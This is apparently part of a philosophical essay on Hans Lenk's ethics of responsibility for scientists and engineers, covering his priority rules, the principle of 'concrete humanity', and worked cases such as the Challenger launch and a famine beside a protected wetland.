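Hermann Lübbe denied that responsibility can extend beyond the power to act. He thought decisions about the side effects of progress belong to politics, and he saw moral appeals to scientists as a sign of helplessness.

Lenk agreed that no scientist bears sole responsibility for what others make of a discovery. Otto Hahn, who discovered nuclear fission, was not responsible for the atomic bomb, although Edward Teller was partly responsible for the hydrogen bomb. But Lenk denied that scientists could therefore do nothing. Some hold strategic positions, where they know about a danger before others do or can refuse work that others cannot do without them. In 1957 eighteen German nuclear physicists publicly opposed nuclear weapons for the West German army, and Lenk believed their declaration was politically effective.

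Lenk and Lübbe disagree less than they seem to. Lenk shares Lübbe's main premise that someone with no influence bears no responsibility. They differ over how much influence scientists have, which varies from case to case. Lenk's demands are also fairly modest. He wants scientists to work with other disciplines and to tell the public, in good time and in plain language, what they have found and what problems it may cause. A scientist can do this without foreseeing every side effect. Lübbe's objection counts against anyone who holds scientists responsible for all technical progress, which Lenk did not do.

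### "The system did it"

In 1984 the German computer scientist Klaus Haefner made the more radical proposal of locating responsibility "within the system" itself. He argued that no one can follow all the branching decisions in a large information system, so no single human being can be responsible for what it decides.

Lenk rejected this because it would make it too easy for anyone involved to excuse themselves by saying that "the system did it". This is a sound practical objection, but it shows only that Haefner's proposal would have bad effects, not that it is wrong. In 2002, Lenk and Maring argued more directly that computers are not moral beings and information systems are not social beings, so human beings must bear the full responsibility for using or misusing them. They added that this thesis "must still be elaborated".

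Under Lenk's definition, whoever is responsible must be able to justify actions to an addressee and before an authority. A computer can print out the steps that led to a result, but on Lenk's view it has accepted no duty and cannot be at fault for breaking one. Lenk does allow corporations to be responsible, although they, like computers, have no minds of their own. He did not compare the two, but he could explain why he treats them differently by pointing out that a corporation consists of people who decide on its behalf, answer for it and can change its course.

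Haefner was right that people often cannot foresee what a complex system will do, even if he was wrong about computers. Lenk's excuse for unforeseeable harm, as he worded it in 1998, covers anything a person "does not know or could not know". Taken literally, this is too broad, because it would also excuse an engineer who never bothered to find out. The excuse is plausible only for effects that nobody could have discovered with reasonable care. A court can still make the operator pay for those effects, but by Lenk's principle nobody is morally at fault. His statement with Maring that human beings bear full responsibility for technical systems therefore cannot mean that somebody is to blame for every harm.

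Lenk called this a dilemma and did not claim to have solved it. He recommended caution with large and dangerous projects and suggested following Karl Popper's "piecemeal" engineering, in which people proceed by small steps and avoid consequences they could not undo. Designers who know they cannot foresee what a system will do can still be responsible for building it so large that they cannot correct their mistakes.

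## Concrete humanity and the rules for conflicting responsibilities

Lenk expected the different types of responsibility to conflict. In an example he used in 2022, a company orders an engineer to dump waste into the Rhine at night. The engineer owes the company loyalty, but the waste would harm the public, and the engineer may face serious consequences for refusing. Lenk offered people facing such conflicts a ranked list of rules and the principle of concrete humanity, meaning humane regard for the people a decision actually affects.

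### What "concrete humanity" means

Lenk's English papers do not formally define "concrete humanity", but his usage distinguishes it from humanity in the abstract, meaning the human species or an ideal of it. He wrote that humanity "becomes effective only in concrete terms". An engineer, for example, can protect particular people, such as the passengers on an aircraft, but not the species in general.

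Concrete humanity is a form of responsibility that includes weighing goods against each other and looking ahead. It differs from human rights, which belong to everybody in every situation and so do not settle what a particular person needs. A hospital can respect all of a frightened patient's rights and still treat the patient inhumanely. Concrete humanity also differs from kindness, which responds to particular people but can be only a feeling or a manner. A manager who comforts the families after an accident is kind, but concrete humanity would have required attention to the danger beforehand.

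The idea entered Lenk's English work gradually. In 1997 he proposed "Humanitas praestat" (humanity comes first) as a slogan for engineers, but had no rule to go with it. His German book *Konkrete Humanität* followed in 1998, and a book on Albert Schweitzer's ethics "as concrete humanity" in 2000. Lenk and Maring made the idea the last of their rules in 2002 and cited the 1998 book for it. Lenk put it in the title of his 2019 English book. By then he had also turned it into a maxim, which his 2022 chapter gives in English as "In case of doubt: defer to concrete humanity!" His Latin version, *in dubio pro humanitate concreta*, echoes the legal principle that gives an accused person the benefit of the doubt.

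### What Lenk took from Schweitzer

Lenk's model of concrete humanity was Schweitzer, a theologian who became a doctor in what is now Gabon. On a river journey in 1915, Schweitzer arrived at "reverence for life" as the basic principle of ethics. He held that all life is equally sacred and refused to rank it. Lenk (2019) recounts in *Naturverantwortung, Humanität und Lebensehrfurcht von Kant zu Schweitzer* that Schweitzer therefore felt like a murderer of bacteria when he cured a patient, and felt guilty about feeding fish to his pelican.

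Lenk admired how Schweitzer lived but doubted his theory. He objected that someone who is responsible for everything without limit is not specifically responsible to anyone. Schweitzer came to see this and later limited the duty to the lives that enter a person's sphere of action. Schweitzer had also tried to derive a duty from a fact, arguing that because other creatures have a will to live, as we do, we must revere it in them. Lenk replied that this conclusion follows only if one adds a norm, for example that people should treat others as they wish others to treat them.

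Schweitzer also refused to lay down rules for practical decisions because he feared they would dull the conscience. Lenk found this needlessly remote from practice. He argued that rules can guide people and make a decision easier while still leaving it to them. A simple distinction between necessary and unnecessary killing would have spared Schweitzer much of his guilt about bacteria. The priority rules supply the kind of guidance that Lenk found lacking in Schweitzer.

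### The priority rules

The list began in 1997 with ten rules, which Lenk called a "first sketch". Lenk and Maring extended it to fifteen in 2002. A box in the 2022 chapter is headed "Twenty Priority Rules" but contains only nineteen. Number 20 is the first of a series of theses printed after the box, which apparently continue the rules' numbering by mistake.

| Comes first | Gives way | Qualification | Since |
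|---|---|---|---|
| Basic moral rights | Avoiding harm, and after that benefit | If equally basic rights conflict, seek a compromise that considers everyone equally | 1997 |
| Universal moral responsibility | Role and task responsibility | Usually | 1997 |
| Direct responsibility in the situation | Responsibility for remote consequences | Not always, if the remote consequences are grave or lasting | 1997 |
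| Personal moral responsibility | Corporate responsibility | None | 1997 |
| The common good | Particular interests | In 2022, only non-moral interests | 1997 |
| Safety | Economic considerations | In 2022, the safe design must also be economically viable | 2002 |
| Ecological aims | Economic aims | In 2022, except in emergencies such as famines and epidemics | 2002 |
| Human and social needs | Protection of nature and species | Only in a conflict, and after trying to compromise | 2002 |
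| Concrete humanity | Abstract demands and universal principles | None | 2002 |

The rules added in 2022 mostly concern the future. They give high priority to the quality of life of later generations and to keeping important options open for them. For example, Lenk wanted people to stop burning so much petroleum in engines, because later generations will need it as a raw material for chemistry.

He also corrected an inconsistency. Under the third rule of 1997 and 2002, people should choose the solution that does the least damage or brings the greatest benefit, even though the fourth rule ranks benefit below avoiding harm. In 2022 he removed benefit from the third rule.

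Lenk and Maring present the rules as a sequence but say they hold only *prima facie*, meaning that a more binding moral obligation can overrule them. Yet they also give basic human rights "absolute priority". The two statements are compatible only if no other obligation is more binding than a basic right, in which case only the other rules on the list can be overruled.

### The Challenger launch

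Lenk told the story of the space shuttle Challenger without applying his rules to it. Robert Lund consented to the launch after his superior, Jerry Mason, told him to put on his "management hat". With the rules in front of him, Lund could have reasoned as follows:

1. The seven astronauts have a right to life. NASA and Lund's firm, Morton Thiokol, have an interest in launching on time, which is not a basic right. Astronauts accept danger, but they can accept only the dangers they know about.
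2. Since no equally basic right stands on the other side, there is nothing to compromise over. A delay costs time and money, while a failure could kill seven people. The benefits of launching on schedule come last.
3. Lund's duties as a manager give way to his universal moral responsibility, which he would have in any job. Lenk wrote in 1997 that engineers' moral responsibilities "cannot be deposited in the cloakroom", so they do not come off with a hat either.
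4. Personal moral responsibility comes before corporate responsibility, so Lund cannot leave the matter to the firm.
5. The engineers fear that the sealing ring will fail in the cold but cannot be certain. Safety comes before purely economic considerations in case of doubt, so they do not need certainty.

The rules imply that Lund should have refused. Concrete humanity supports the same answer by shifting his attention from the schedule to the people on board, but the other rules are enough to reach that answer without it.

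The rules do not specify how much doubt is enough to stop a launch. Every launch carries some risk, so if any doubt were sufficient, no shuttle would ever fly. It is also unclear what Lund should have done if Mason had overruled him. Lenk held that an engineer need not become a martyr and lose the job, but may not blindly carry out unethical orders. Lund could have met this standard by withholding his consent and recording his reasons. Lenk asked whether engineers in such cases should also warn the public, but he did not answer. The question is a real one for employees, because the firm later transferred Allen MacDonald and Roger Boisjoly, two of the engineers who had warned against the launch, and they regarded this as a kind of punishment.

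### A famine beside a protected wetland

Lenk names famine as an emergency in which economic use may come before ecology, but he does not work through a case. Suppose a drought leaves villagers beside a protected wetland without food. They could survive by fishing and grazing cattle there, but this would damage a rare bird's habitat.

The villagers' right to life comes first. Ecology normally outranks economic use, but that ranking does not apply during the famine. Human needs prevail over the protection of a species if the two truly conflict, so the authorities have to find out whether they do. If trucks can bring grain within days, they can feed the villagers and keep the wetland closed. Otherwise they should open it, but only as far and for as long as the famine requires, because the rules also protect future generations from the exhaustion of resources.

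After the box, Lenk wrote that ecology should usually come before purely economic interests "in cases of urgency". This seems to conflict with the box, where urgency is the exception to that ranking. He presumably meant ecological emergencies in the later remark and human ones in the box.

The case becomes much harder if the wetland also supplies a town downstream with drinking water and grazing would spoil that water for decades, because there are then human needs on both sides. Lenk usually puts direct responsibilities first because they are urgent, but he wants people to consider how serious and lasting the remote effects are. The authorities would have to compare hunger now with decades of bad water, and the rules don't specify how much weight to give each. Under the rules, burdens should be divided fairly, which here might mean opening the wetland for one season and bringing the town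 water from elsewhere.

A preference for the concrete can also become a preference for whoever is nearby, because hungry people at the fence are easier to notice than townspeople who will lack clean water in ten years. Lenk himself had argued that love of one's neighbour no longer suffices in an age of global technology. His principle avoids this objection only if "concrete" refers to actual people with particular needs, wherever they live. An example from 2022 suggests that it does, since Lenk included the effect of coffee prices on the livelihoods of farmers in developing countries among the remote consequences for which people are indirectly responsible.

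### Can concrete humanity override moral rights?

Lenk ranks universal moral responsibility above role responsibilities, but he also ranks concrete humanity above universal principles. If universal moral responsibility is one of these principles, concrete humanity could override it, and perhaps also the moral rights at the top of the list.

The word "universal" causes part of the problem. In the 2002 wording, concrete humanity outranks "abstract requirements and formal universal principles". Universal moral responsibility binds anyone in the same situation, but it concerns the well-being of particular people. Lund's duty to the seven astronauts was universal in this sense, yet entirely concrete rather than abstract or merely formal.

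The question remains whether concrete humanity overrides rights or only guides people in applying them. Lenk and Maring mention a doctor in intensive care who must decide whether a treatment is still reasonable for a patient. They hold that the commandment against killing and medical ethics both apply, and that the doctor should decide with "practical humanity" in mind. If concrete humanity overrode rights, the doctor could end the treatment against the patient's will because death seemed kinder. If it were only a guide, the patient would keep the right to decide, and the doctor would use concrete humanity to judge what is best for a patient who can no longer speak.

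The texts mostly support treating concrete humanity as guidance. Lenk and Maring give rights absolute priority, and in their example the commandment continues to apply. In 2022 Lenk called basic moral rights inviolable and wrote that only concrete humanity makes the general idea of humanity "tangible", which suggests that concrete humanity puts the general idea into practice rather than replacing it. The words "in case of doubt" also limit the maxim to cases that clear rights have not already settled.

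But the wording is inconsistent. In 2022 Lenk dropped the word "formal", so concrete humanity now outranks all universal principles. Its place in the list is also odd, because it takes precedence over principles in general but comes fifteenth in what he and Maring had called a sequence. Lenk could have removed the doubt by adding that concrete humanity may never override a basic right.

Somebody also has to judge what is humane. In his closing theses of 2022, Lenk makes the individual's conscience decisive when responsibilities conflict, but adds that it cannot be the only foundation. He was right to add this, because people can easily persuade themselves that they are being humane. Mason could have told himself that a punctual launch would protect the jobs of Thiokol's workers, who are also actual people. Lenk wanted experts and the public to discuss and review the priority rules. This may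 improve the rules over the years, but it would not have helped Lund on the day before the launch.

Lenk and Maring deny that there are ready-made solutions and hope that the rules will help people solve conflicts "or at least" sort them out. The rules still do more than list considerations, because anyone who wants to put profit before safety has to justify an exception. They are weakest when the sizes of the safety gain and the cost matter. If a tiny gain in safety would cost a fortune, ranking safety above cost gives the wrong answer. Lenk avoids this by requiring that a safe design be economically viable, but this lets cost count against safety, which the ranking was meant to prevent.

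### Animals, ecosystems and future people

Lenk extended humane regard beyond people now alive, arguing mainly against Kant, who held that human beings have duties only to other human beings. Kant thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it dulls a person's sympathy for other people. Lenk asked whether, on this view, Robinson Crusoe could torture as many animals as he liked while alone on his island. He rejected the assumption that only a being with duties can have rights. He agreed that only humans can bear responsibility, but held that they can be responsible to beings that have no duties in return.

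Lenk said such beings have "quasi-rights". An animal cannot make a claim, so a human representative must make one on its behalf, as a guardian does for a small child. Lenk suggested a public commissioner for this. A quasi-right to exist is weaker than a human right. It means nobody may destroy a living being or an ecosystem without a special justification, such as saving human lives.

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher would grant such rights only to animals that can suffer. Lenk thought this boundary arbitrary, because it would make the destruction of simpler creatures morally irrelevant. He was willing to include every living thing that maintains itself as an integrated system, though probably not the smallpox virus.

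It is less clear how much people must do for these beings. Michael Bartsch, a lawyer with whom Lenk had taught seminars, wrote to him around 1981 that the law can protect nature by forbidding harmful acts. A ban on importing ivory, for example, protects elephants without anyone having to settle who holds the right. But Bartsch thought people should have to intervene only where they have created the danger themselves, so they would not have had to save the dinosaurs. Lenk saw a broader duty not to let species die out. Bartsch's limit is easier to defend, because without it people would have to protect species from natural dangers too.

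Another difficulty is that future people do not exist yet and so cannot hold rights in the ordinary sense. Lenk took up Birnbacher's suggestion of conditional rights, under which people alive in 2300 would have a claim to a reasonably intact environment, but nobody has a right to be born. In 1998 Lenk added that no couple has a duty to have children, although people living today are jointly responsible for preventing human extinction. This joint responsibility is easiest to accept as a duty to keep the earth habitable, which everyone can help to fulfil.

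The 2019 article ends by extending the maxim that people should decide for concrete humanity in case of doubt, so that it also covers other living beings and ecosystems. In the wetland example, both the villagers and the birds would then get the benefit of the doubt. The authorities could no longer use the maxim to choose between them and would have to fall back on the rule that human needs prevail in a true conflict.

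### What Lenk asks of scientists

The fifteen theses that close the 2022 chapter start from Lenk's view that co-responsibility grows with power and knowledge. In genetic engineering and similar fields, a result can lead to an application almost at once, so Lenk thinks even basic researchers there face questions about how their results are used.

Most of the theses are about how to put this responsibility into practice. Lenk says scientists should learn to recognise the types of responsibility and the conflicts between them, which he regards as training the conscience. Their institutions should hold hearings and protect people who act on moral grounds. He also calls for experiments on how groups behave, and says philosophers have a duty to learn enough about research to be useful to researchers. In the fourteenth thesis, he makes concrete humanity a central guiding principle. In the fifteenth,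 he concedes that the ethical debate has barely begun.

Karl Popper had proposed that students of applied science make a promise modelled on the Hippocratic oath. Lenk liked the idea but expected little from such an oath, which he found too general, too easy to accept and too hard to enforce. The incentives of a scientific career also work against it. Lenk cited a 1976 study of American medical researchers by Bernard Barber, who found that ambitious but less successful scientists were especially likely to disregard ethics in experiments on people.

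Ethics committees can do more when the danger is definite. Before a drug trial, researchers can specify the risks to participants fairly precisely, and a committee can examine them. Lenk rejected a permanent committee for science as a whole, because its members would have to predict discoveries and their consequences.

In 1998 Lenk described a social trap in professional codes, in which people who obey a code may be at a disadvantage to those who secretly break it. Better wording cannot change that, so he wanted institutions to back the codes, and with Maring he called for legal support for employees pressured because of their high ethical standards. He also wanted codes to set priorities. In 2022 he criticised the 2014 recommendations on security-relevant research by the German Research Foundation and the national academy Leopoldina. The recommendations mention a "special responsibility"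 of scientists but do not distinguish its types or offer rules for conflicts, and they mostly state what scientists "can" do where Lenk wanted "should".

Lenk's maxim, "defer to concrete humanity," has some of the faults he found in oaths. It is very general, hardly anyone would reject it, and nobody can enforce it. By his own standard, it remains a mere appeal unless ranked rules specify what it requires and institutions protect engineers who act on it.
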